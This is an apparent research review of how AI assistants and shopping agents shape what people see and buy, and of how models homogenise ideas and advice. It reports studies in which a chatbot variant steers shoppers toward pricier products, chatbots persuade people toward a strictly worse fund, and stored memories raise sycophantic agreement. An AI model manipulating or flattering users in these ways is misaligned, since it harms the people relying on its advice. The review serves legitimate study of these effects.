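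This is weak evidence against popularity bias, though. Only brands tracked by the market-research firm, mostly category leaders, had a salience score, so the comparison provides little evidence about how small brands fare against large ones. Across 82 brands, the number of Google searches for a brand was the best predictor of its prominence in the lists, followed by how much people discussed it online, and both are also kinds of popularity. The models' recommendations may be more closely related to how much people search for and talk about a brand than to how many people have heard of it, but the data can't show whether that attention causes the recommendations.

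The experiment also left out search results and information about the user, which shape real answers, and the researchers told the models to return only brand names. A person using the same model in an app with search on might see different brands.

### What a more detailed request changes

An assistant's main advantage over a bestseller list is that people can tell it what they need. Malthouse and colleagues therefore wrote 20 detailed requests per category. In one, a teacher who takes students on outdoor trips wanted a waterproof jacket that was tough, affordable and "practical, not trendy". The researchers tracked two brands that market to such buyers but had been missing from the simple lists.

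| Type of request | Craftsman drills: share of lists | L.L.Bean jackets: share of lists |
|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed description of needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Wording from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The bottom row shows that the models had information about both brands. In recommender terms, the brands were reachable, but mainly for someone who already knew how the company describes its products. The middle row is more relevant to ordinary shoppers, who had a fair chance of hearing about Craftsman when they described their needs, but almost no chance of hearing about L.L.Bean.

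Malthouse and colleagues chose these two brands because the models had omitted them, so the table can't show how much detailed requests widen the options in general. Adding a brand to a five-name list pushes another one out, so a detailed request may give a shopper a better list but not a longer one. Recommendations could still spread over more brands if many shoppers with different needs made detailed requests.

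### Shares of recommendations and shares of sales

Żatuchin's evidence better supports the idea that assistants spread attention. The study covered 50 brands in five industries, from consulting to online retail. Żatuchin asked three systems 250 questions, five times each, in February 2026 and again in September. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered from their training data, while Perplexity's sonar-pro searched the web.

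In February, recommendations in every industry were spread more evenly among brands than company size was. Among the ten business-software brands, the three most recommended received 43% of all mentions, while the three largest had about 94% of the combined revenue. In consulting, the figures were 42% and 51%. Larger brands tended to get more recommendations, but the link was clear only in business software and financial technology.

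Part of this evenness comes from the counting method. When an answer names five brands, each counts equally, although the buyer will probably choose one. If most buyers took the first name, sales made through assistants could be far more concentrated than the mentions. Żatuchin also counted only the ten brands selected for each industry, so the figures don't show whether small companies outside the sample had any chance of being mentioned. On 204 of the 250 questions, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers, so there was usually a brand that anyone asking would probably see.

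The most frequently named brand was the same across all three systems on 57.2% of questions in February and 60.8% in September, and on the rest it depended on the system. The two that answered without live search matched each other more closely than either matched Perplexity, which is consistent with live search bringing in different brands. A shopper who consults a second assistant may therefore learn more from one that searches.

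### Agents in a simulated shop

Some assistants choose a product from a shop's page on the user's behalf. In 2025, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES to study how these assistants choose (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*). ACES shows an AI agent a page of eight products in two rows of four, and the agent picks one. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

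The researchers first kept the products the same and shuffled their positions. The agents often concentrated on a few products and never chose some of the others, and the favourites varied by model. All eight products were on the page every time, so this narrowing happened after the agents had been shown every option.

Allouah and colleagues then varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels at random. This separates their effects, as the shuffled hotel lists at Expedia did for people. They fitted a model that gives every product a score:

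score = position + labels + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ · rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + θ

The term θ covers everything else about the product, such as its brand and photograph. The chance that the agent picks product j is:

P(j) = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σ exp(scoreₖ)

Adding x to a product's score therefore multiplies its odds of being chosen by eˣ. For GPT-4.1, the shop's "Overall Pick" label adds 0.802 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.23. The label would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 19.9% (odds of 2.23 to 9).

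The figures below come from applying the same arithmetic to the published estimates. The first three rows assume eight identical products, so an agent with no position bias would choose each position 12.5% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices going to the top row | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Most favoured place | Second in top row, 27% | First in top row, 39% | Third in top row, 20% |
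| Effective number of places, out of eight | 6.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| A 10% chance after adding a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| A 10% chance after adding an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but the best position within it differed between models, so a shop can't design one page that treats products equally for every agent. Telling the agents to ignore position weakened the bias without removing it.

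Some models still favored the first product when Allouah and colleagues gave them a plain list of data instead of a web page, so the bias did not come only from how the models read a page. First place multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.9 for GPT-4.1, compared with last place. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear preference for first place. Labels often had a larger effect in this format than on a web page. For example, a "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of being chosen by GPT-4.1 from 10% to about 1.8%.

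The label results suggest that agents are somewhat resistant to advertising but very responsive to the shop's own endorsements. A seller who pays for a place in the top row may still gain overall, because the position helps more than the advertising label hurts. A shop could steer agents more effectively by choosing which products to call its overall picks.

Sellers also have some influence over what the agents choose. The researchers had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The product's share of choices rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but about a quarter produced significant gains.

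The agents in ACES had an easier job than a real shopper. They didn't read reviews, scroll to a second page or go back to compare products, and they knew nothing about the user. The experiments also didn't include human shoppers, so they can't show whether people would have chosen a wider range of products from the same pages.

### Newer agents

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. While the ACES experiments were under way, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The preview had tended to avoid products in the top row, but the final version favored them. How often the agent chose each product also changed sharply, even though the shop stayed the same.

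Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues later tested models from the end of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and reported the same general pattern on a poster. The effect of a product's position still differed between models, and agents still chose products less often when they were labeled as sponsored and more often when the shop endorsed them. Newer models had improved on simple tests with one right answer. When one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise equal ones, GPT-4o had failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had always chosen it. Models that passed such tests still had a position bias, which matters most when no product is clearly best.

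*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce a listing's chance of being inspected. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. An agent may therefore consider options that a person would not scroll down to, even if it then buys one near the top.

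*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much being listed first is worth to a product, as a percentage of its price. When headphones cost the same and nothing else set them apart, every model tested almost always chose the first pair listed. For the models most sensitive to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a slightly lower price on another pair could offset it. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that barely responded to price.

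In ACES, by contrast, the estimates imply that moving up a row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a price increase of about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments used different products and models, so the gap doesn't prove that agents are improving. But it does show that the effect of position bias can range from breaking ties between equally good products to making an agent overpay.

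### From bestsellers to established brands

The most direct evidence on human shoppers comes from *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025). Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

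People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the steering version, averaging more than a euro. Chatbot users and searchers bought products with similar customer ratings, and Zac and Gal conclude in an article for ProMarket that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality.

They attribute this partly to a change in which products people saw. Amazon's search favours items that sell well, while the chatbots directed people towards established brands, which often charge more. In larger simulations without human shoppers, a few such brands dominated the top places. They attribute the rest to the chatbots' wording, especially in the steering version, which told one participant looking for a black T-shirt that it was worth investing "just a bit more" in something that would last.

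A bestseller list and a chatbot can therefore both concentrate attention, but on different products. A cheap T-shirt from an unknown maker can reach the top of Amazon's results by selling well, but it is less likely to appear in a chatbot's answer if nobody writes about it. Malthouse and colleagues found that the models favored expensive drills and jackets, which fits this explanation. But the same models also left out L.L.Bean and Black+Decker, so being old and famous evidently isn't enough to be recommended.

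The experiment covered only one type of product on a small budget, with about 66 people per group if the groups were equal. Customer ratings are also a crude measure of quality, because they may not reflect how long a T-shirt lasts or how well it fits. Chatbot users might have spent more because they got something they preferred, but that seems less likely because they trusted the chatbot less than others trusted search, and found the task harder.

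Other findings suggest that assistants can widen discovery. Detailed requests brought Craftsman into a third of the lists, recommendations were more evenly spread than revenue in Żatuchin's sample, and Wadi and Ma's agents looked at more listings than people do. But these findings cover only what a system names or inspects, and none shows that people considered or bought from a wider range. Zac and Gal, by contrast, observed real purchases. For small or cheap brands, the evidence that assistants narrow exposure is therefore stronger than the evidence that they widen it, though it rests mainly on one modest experiment.

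### Buying inside the chat

Fortune (2025) reported in November on a rush of new shopping tools before the holidays. Amazon had updated Rufus, Google had introduced a checkout feature that could buy on a user's behalf, and OpenAI had released a free tool that could write personalized gift guides. According to IBM's *Own the agentic commerce experience*, people could by then buy from Etsy and Shopify merchants without leaving ChatGPT, and Perplexity offered one-click checkout to US subscribers. In January 2026, Google announced instant checkout in Gemini with Walmart, Shopify, Wayfair and other retailers, according to Evertune's *Shopping Experiences Proliferate on ChatGPT*.

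The direct-checkout model has shifted since the 2025 launches, according to the trend-tracking site Envisioning, so those launches are a poor guide to what any assistant now sells directly. If an assistant can complete purchases from some shops but only link to others, the shops with direct checkout have an advantage even when the list itself is neutral, because buying from the others takes more effort.

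Few online purchases came directly through chatbots in 2025. Kaiser and Schulze studied 973 online shops and found that visitors from ChatGPT were much less likely to buy than those from Google Search, email or affiliate links, according to Digiday's *E-commerce sites see low sales from ChatGPT traffic, new study finds*. ChatGPT supplied less than 0.2% of the shops' traffic, according to Modern Retail. This figure probably understates its influence, since someone who reads a brand name in ChatGPT and then types it into Google counts as a visitor from Google. IBM, which sells services to retailers, surveyed over 18,000 consumers and reports that their use of AI applications had grown by 62% in two years, but that figure doesn't show how much they used them for shopping.

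### Advertising and sponsored advice

Zac and Gal note that companies offering conversational recommendations are also experimenting with adverts in the results. Users are used to seeing adverts beside search engine results, but a payment that affects the assistant's answer is harder to notice because they can't see what the assistant would have recommended without the payment.

Who owns the assistant also matters. An article by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a theoretical paper that compares a shop's own assistant to rented bowling shoes. The assistant is convenient and suits the shop, but the customer doesn't own it, and the shop has a reason to design it to favour the seller. An agent that customers bring with them is less exposed to the shop's influence, though its developer could still take money from sellers.

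Experiments suggest that sponsored advice can be very effective. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants in total, in which randomly chosen e-books were sponsored. Substantially more people selected the sponsored books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had a traditional placement in search results. Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. By that measure, the chatbot group did not value their books significantly less, so there was no firm evidence that the sponsorship left them with books they didn't want.

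In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better, so the right choice did not depend on taste. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had a significantly smaller effect.

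The chatbot did harm even though both funds remained available throughout. It was just as persuasive when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. In ACES, the AI agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label. The people in the fund experiment apparently didn't discount the chatbot's advice in a similar way, so labelling sponsored advice may not be enough to protect them.

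## AI assistants that advise and choose for many people at once

People use AI assistants for shopping, but they also ask them open questions, such as what to call a business or how to handle a difficult boss. Like a friend, an assistant offers only a few suggestions, but people have different friends, and very large numbers of them ask the same few models. If those models tend to give the same answers, each person may get useful advice while the population ends up with fewer ideas overall.

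### Letting an agent choose films, books and podcasts

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, tested what happens when an assistant chooses for people. They had 348 people pick 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, which held 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Two agents built on GPT-5 mini then picked the same number of items for each person. The generic agent had no information about the person. The personalized agent had a 20-line summary written by another model from the person's past ChatGPT conversations.

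The researchers measured a list's distinctiveness by the inverse popularity of its items, so a list of little-known films scores higher than a list of hits. They measured its diversity by the entropy of its topics and by the average distance between its items in a space where similar items lie close together.

| Difference from people's own choices, in standard deviations | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
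|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −1.42 | +0.48 |
| Topic entropy | +0.25 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Distance between items | +0.26 | −0.17 |

The generic agent chose much more popular titles than people did, but from a wider range of topics. It had no information to distinguish one person from another, so it would probably give everyone much the same list. When the agent was personalized, it chose less popular titles than people did, but the items on each person's list became more alike.

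Personalization also did not preserve differences in how adventurous people were. People who chose unusual or varied items themselves were generally no more likely to get such items from their agent. The main exception was an agent given the person's earlier choices from the same catalogue, which reflected these differences better but narrowed the lists more. Agents that picked items one at a time also lost more variety than agents that picked the whole list at once, perhaps because they chose each film without balancing it against the others.

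In another part of the project, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 US users already followed. Matz and colleagues compared its choices with a random pick from each pair. The generic and personalized agents both favoured popular pages, but the effect was more than 2.5 times as large for the generic agent. The personalized agent reduced topic diversity more than the generic one. Personalization weakened the preference for popular options in both experiments, but it took people further from the mainstream than their own choices only in the catalogue experiment.

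Inverse popularity measures how much people differ only indirectly, because an agent could recommend the same obscure film to everyone. The experiments also did not test whether people would have enjoyed the agents' picks. They suggest that delegating a choice has a larger effect than rearranging the options. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order and others in an order chosen by ChatGPT, with or without personalization. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were.

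### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They then represented each answer's meaning as a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which has a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

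These numbers need a baseline, because two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides one by comparing answers with different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.1 for answers to unrelated questions, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since their pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

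Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original experiment had no human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may simply reflect human habits.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for single words, which avoids the problem of measuring similarity. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. For 20 of the categories, earlier surveys had recorded the first example that came to people's minds. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of those 20.

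| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share naming oak as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Effective number of answers, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The bottom row counts only each model's most frequent answer, so that a model, like a person, has one vote.

The comparison is imperfect because the people were US undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. But a more varied group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap between people and models. In one category, countries, the models gave clearly more varied answers than the people did. Among the Americans, 66% named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

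A second opinion from another assistant often adds little, because models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When a model names a condiment other than ketchup, it names mustard 91% of the time. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models gave the most common answers less often. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, so its users would get a less common answer but no more variety from asking again.

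Naming a tree has no consequences, and Parikh's method can't show whether models answer as uniformly when someone asks about a divorce or a career. But unlike the earlier evidence, the results compare models directly with people without depending on how researchers measure similarity.

### Better stories that are more alike

People can adapt or reject an assistant's suggestions, which might restore some variety. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five such ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

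When writers could get up to five ideas from AI, ratings of their stories' novelty rose by 8.1% and ratings of usefulness, which covered whether a story could become a publishable book, rose by 9.0%. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. But stories written with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another. For writers offered one idea, the increase in similarity equalled 10.7% of the range of scores among unaided writers, and for those offered five, it equalled 8.9%.

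Doshi and Hauser compare writing stories with AI to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, also finds that working with AI reduces the diversity of ideas. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites experiments in which each human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as a GPT-4 essay did.

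The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment could not tell the model anything about themselves or what they wanted. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) argue that this uniform prompting caused the convergence. They had GPT-4o produce story ideas in the style of ten invented characters with different backgrounds and tastes. On a 100-point scale, ideas from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for ideas that GPT-4 produced from the original kind of prompt. People given the more varied ideas wrote stories that differed from one another as much as those of unaided writers.

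This is good evidence that AI help doesn't have to make people's work more alike. But the researchers designed the characters and distributed their ideas. When writers each type a similar request into the same chatbot, their situation is closer to the original experiment.

### Why the answers converge

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they pick up the same associations. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that the loss of diversity starts with gaps and biases in the data, and that models then exaggerate whatever the data over-represents.

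Parikh's results support the idea of exaggeration. If models named examples in proportion to how often the words occur in ordinary text, the top answer in each category would average 12% of responses, but it averaged 63%. Word frequency also doesn't determine which answer models give most often. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetable answers.

Much of the exaggeration seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer in comparisons. Raters tend to favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). If 60% of raters prefer the river metaphor, training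 can lead the model to use it almost every time.

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety more. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss to preference training and finds that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity. Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage, and found the largest change at supervised fine-tuning. In one model, the share of answers that matched the usual one rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and then hardly changed. Before fine-tuning, the model already ranked the usual answer above its main rivals in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning apparently strengthened an existing tendency. The two findings may differ because one-word answers and longer texts lose variety in different ways.

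The way a model turns probabilities into words also matters. It gives each possible next piece of text a score zᵢ, which the software converts into a probability:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the model's choice more random. As T approaches zero, the model always takes the top-scoring option. Raising T helps only if the scores are fairly close. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly between options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. It also reports gaps of more than 14 between the top scores in some cases. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the top option about 1.2 million times as likely as the next. At a temperature of 2, the top option is still about 1,100 times as likely.

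AI assistants need not converge on the same suggestions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models are too varied for their task, and that further fine-tuning can bring variety closer to a chosen target, whether a model starts with too much or too little.

### Asking for more variety

Asking for something unusual gets more varied answers from AI models, but most of the answers are still the same few. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with four when the request didn't specify an unusual one, but durian made up 44% of the answers and the top three fruits made up 84%.

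Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the answers less similar on most measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, down from 48%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Rewording a request therefore seems to affect how a model expresses its ideas more than how many ideas it produces.

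Another method, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". Software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The method relies on tuned models being better at describing a range of answers than at sampling from it.

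Schaeffer and colleagues' results on metaphors about time give some indirect support for asking models for several answers. The prompt asked for one metaphor, but a few models responded with a list. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all responses, but 1.9 among responses that gave only one. Of the 37 different metaphors, 26 appeared only in the lists. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models, so this was not a controlled test of asking for a list. It does show that models can produce alternatives that their single answers rarely include.

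Asking for a list has limits, too, because two people who each ask for five ideas may get the same five.

### How memory enters the prompt

An assistant with memory usually relies on the same model for every user. The software around it adds personal information to each prompt. After a conversation, it extracts facts such as "prefers Python" and stores them. When the user asks something new, it searches the store for related entries and places them beside the question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, write this as:

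M = W(H), r = R(M, q), y ~ π(· | q, r)

An assistant with memory turns its conversation history with a user into stored memories. When the user asks a question, the assistant retrieves the related memories and uses them, along with the question, to produce an answer. Some systems skip the extraction and retrieve passages from old conversations instead.

Memory retrieval can bring irrelevant facts into the prompt, so developers may add instructions about how the model should use them. One prompt template in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tells the model that most retrieved memories will be off-topic and that a generic answer is better than one that forces in personal details.

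### Memory and narrower advice

Tan and colleagues tested whether memory narrows an AI assistant's answers when a stored preference is related to the question but does not settle it. For example, someone who likes Python for one kind of program might ask which language to use for a very different kind. They took 1,000 preferences from real chatbot conversations, mixed each one into a longer history and wrote a new question for it. Six models answered each question ten times, with no history, with the full history in the prompt, or with one of five memory systems. Another model then grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user.

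| | No history | Full history | Memory systems, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy of answers | Baseline | +2% | −34% |
| Questions with only one distinct answer in ten attempts | 6% | 9.5% | 34% |

The narrowing was much greater when software extracted or retrieved the relevant part of the history than when the model received all of it. This is probably because a memory system places a remark about Python, for example, right beside the question, while the full history surrounds it with thousands of words on other subjects. Adding more unrelated conversations to the history generally reduced the narrowing.

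Users could do little about it. Asking for diverse answers had almost no effect in these tests, and raising the temperature above 1 did not close the gap.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that narrower answers may sometimes be better, because a Python programmer may well want to keep using Python. They selected questions that produced varied answers without memory, so the effect on everyday questions may be smaller. They also measured variety for one user at a time. Differences between users' memories could make answers more varied across the population, much as the personalized agents in the film experiment moved away from the hits.

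Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked at whether the missing options would have been useful. They combined 50 invented user profiles with 100 requests for advice, collected every option that the models suggested to anyone, and marked the ones that suited each user. They could then calculate the share of suitable options that an answer included:

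recall = suitable options in the answer / all suitable options

If eight options suit a user and the assistant mentions four, recall is 50%. Adding profiles and retrieved memories worsened narrowing scores by an average of 41.7% across 13 models. The users were fictional, and someone else judged what suited them. Even so, this is stronger evidence of harm than a fall in entropy, because the models left out options that suited the user.

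### Memory and agreement

An assistant can also narrow someone's options by endorsing the plan they already have. A person who plans to confront their sister may never consider the alternatives if the assistant tells them they are right to do it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement or flattery.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 US students, who averaged 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without context from these conversations, and counted how often the advice failed to point out any fault on the user's side. Adding a memory profile of the student raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. In a separate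 test with two models, explanations of political topics moved closer to the students' views only when the model could correctly infer those views from the conversations.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave 14 models messages written for invented users, with or without a one-paragraph profile. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have corrected or challenged the user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

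The profile's effect shrank to 3.87 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds that memory systems increase sycophancy more than plain chat history does, and that much of the increase comes from the extraction step. Both results fit Tan and colleagues' finding that condensed memories narrow answers more than a full history does. Developers could therefore reduce these effects without giving up memory, for instance by leaving the profile out when someone asks for a judgement or a range of ideas.

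### Options people had not considered

The strongest argument for assistants is that people often overlook good options on their own. Someone deciding whether to accept a new job or stay in their current one may not think to ask for a transfer. An assistant that suggests a transfer widens that person's options, even if it makes the same suggestion to everyone.

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) provides direct evidence because it measured the options that people seriously considered, which most research on repetitive answers does not. Participants faced a decision between options they had named themselves, and some met AI-generated versions of their future selves who had taken different paths. When the system added a third path of its own, consideration of alternatives outside the person's original set rose more than sevenfold. Few people consider such alternatives unprompted,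 so even a small absolute increase can produce a large multiple. A vivid future self is also more persuasive than an item in a chatbot's list, and participants who changed their decision reported weaker intentions to act on it.

The evidence that AI assistants narrow options mostly concerns what many people receive in total, or what one person receives when the assistant's memory of that person influences the answer. It does not show that someone who asks an assistant a single question ends up with fewer options than someone who asks nobody, and two experiments give some reason to doubt that. In Matz and colleagues' catalogue experiment, the generic agent chose from more topics than people did, and the personalized agent chose less popular titles. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers with the fewest ideas of their own benefited most from the model's ideas.

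## Feeds redesigned by researchers, users and regulators

Developers control some of the settings that affect how much a feed or an assistant narrows what people see, such as how it uses memory. Outsiders usually can't change those settings, but some researchers have found a way to alter social media feeds inside the user's browser. Platforms have begun to let people describe the feed they want, and EU law requires the largest ones to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling.

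### Five alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. They had chosen three of the algorithms through a competition among researchers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the presidential election. The 9,386 US participants installed a browser extension that intercepted roughly the first 30 to 50 posts whenever they opened a feed on a desktop computer, and sent the posts' text to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and returned the result after half a second. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, so any delay affected everyone equally.

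| Ranking | Change to the feed | How it selected posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments | Favoured signs of compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments | Did the same, but also marked down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts | Favoured posts that contradict party stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations |
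| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues | Favoured posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
| Add News | Added news posts and removed nothing | Matched posts from 95 outlets to the topics in each user's feed |

The first two rankings could not show anything the platform had left out, but they moved posts by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three brought in posts from elsewhere.

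Add News was the most direct attempt to widen exposure. The researchers selected outlets that two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered highly reliable. They gave moderate outlets half the weight and left-leaning and right-leaning outlets a quarter each. Software then compared the outlets' recent posts with 50 posts from each participant's feed and queued the most similar ones. This step did not account for political balance, so someone whose feed was full of posts about a subject that mainly right-leaning outlets cover may have received mostly right-leaning news.

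Even if the balance had stayed intact, the change would have been small, because added news could make up at most 15% of a user's daily posts. Suppose a feed is 60% left-leaning, 30% moderate and 10% right-leaning. If news in the intended proportions fills 15% of the new feed, the shares become about 55%, 33% and 12%, and the effective number of options rises from about 2.5 to 2.6.

### What the new rankings changed

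In their main analysis, Stray and colleagues pooled all five rankings and compared them with the control group. An index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own.

Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The researchers could not explain the difference, but the rise on X shows that a platform's own ranking doesn't always keep people there longest. An index covering users' useful, meaningful and upsetting experiences worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

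Participants' news knowledge did not change, even with Add News. But the test was crude. It asked whether each of five headlines was true, all drawn from the top political stories of the previous two weeks, which many people would have heard about anyway. Participants could have learned a lot about less prominent subjects from the added posts without scoring higher.

Taken individually, only two of the five rankings significantly reduced polarization. Add News reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and the version that also marked down toxic posts reduced it by 0.042. The other three estimates were also reductions, and the experiment was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another.

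Add News and Challenging Stereotypes worsened users' experiences the most, by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues suggest that both may have replaced political posts that people valued. That could explain the result for Challenging Stereotypes, but Add News only moved other posts further down. Their other suggestion, that news is often upsetting, fits Add News better.

The effect on polarization is small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so it could be a chance result. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although similar proportions dropped out of every group. But the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the effect might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings.

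### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter experiment on X that focused on hostility. *Science* published the paper in 2025 under another title. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

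Some participants used an unchanged feed for three days, then spent a week with hostile posts moved far down the feed. They saw 91% fewer hostile posts than a control group, and their warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, other participants got extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. They saw 23% more hostile posts than their control group, and their warmth fell by 2.5 points.

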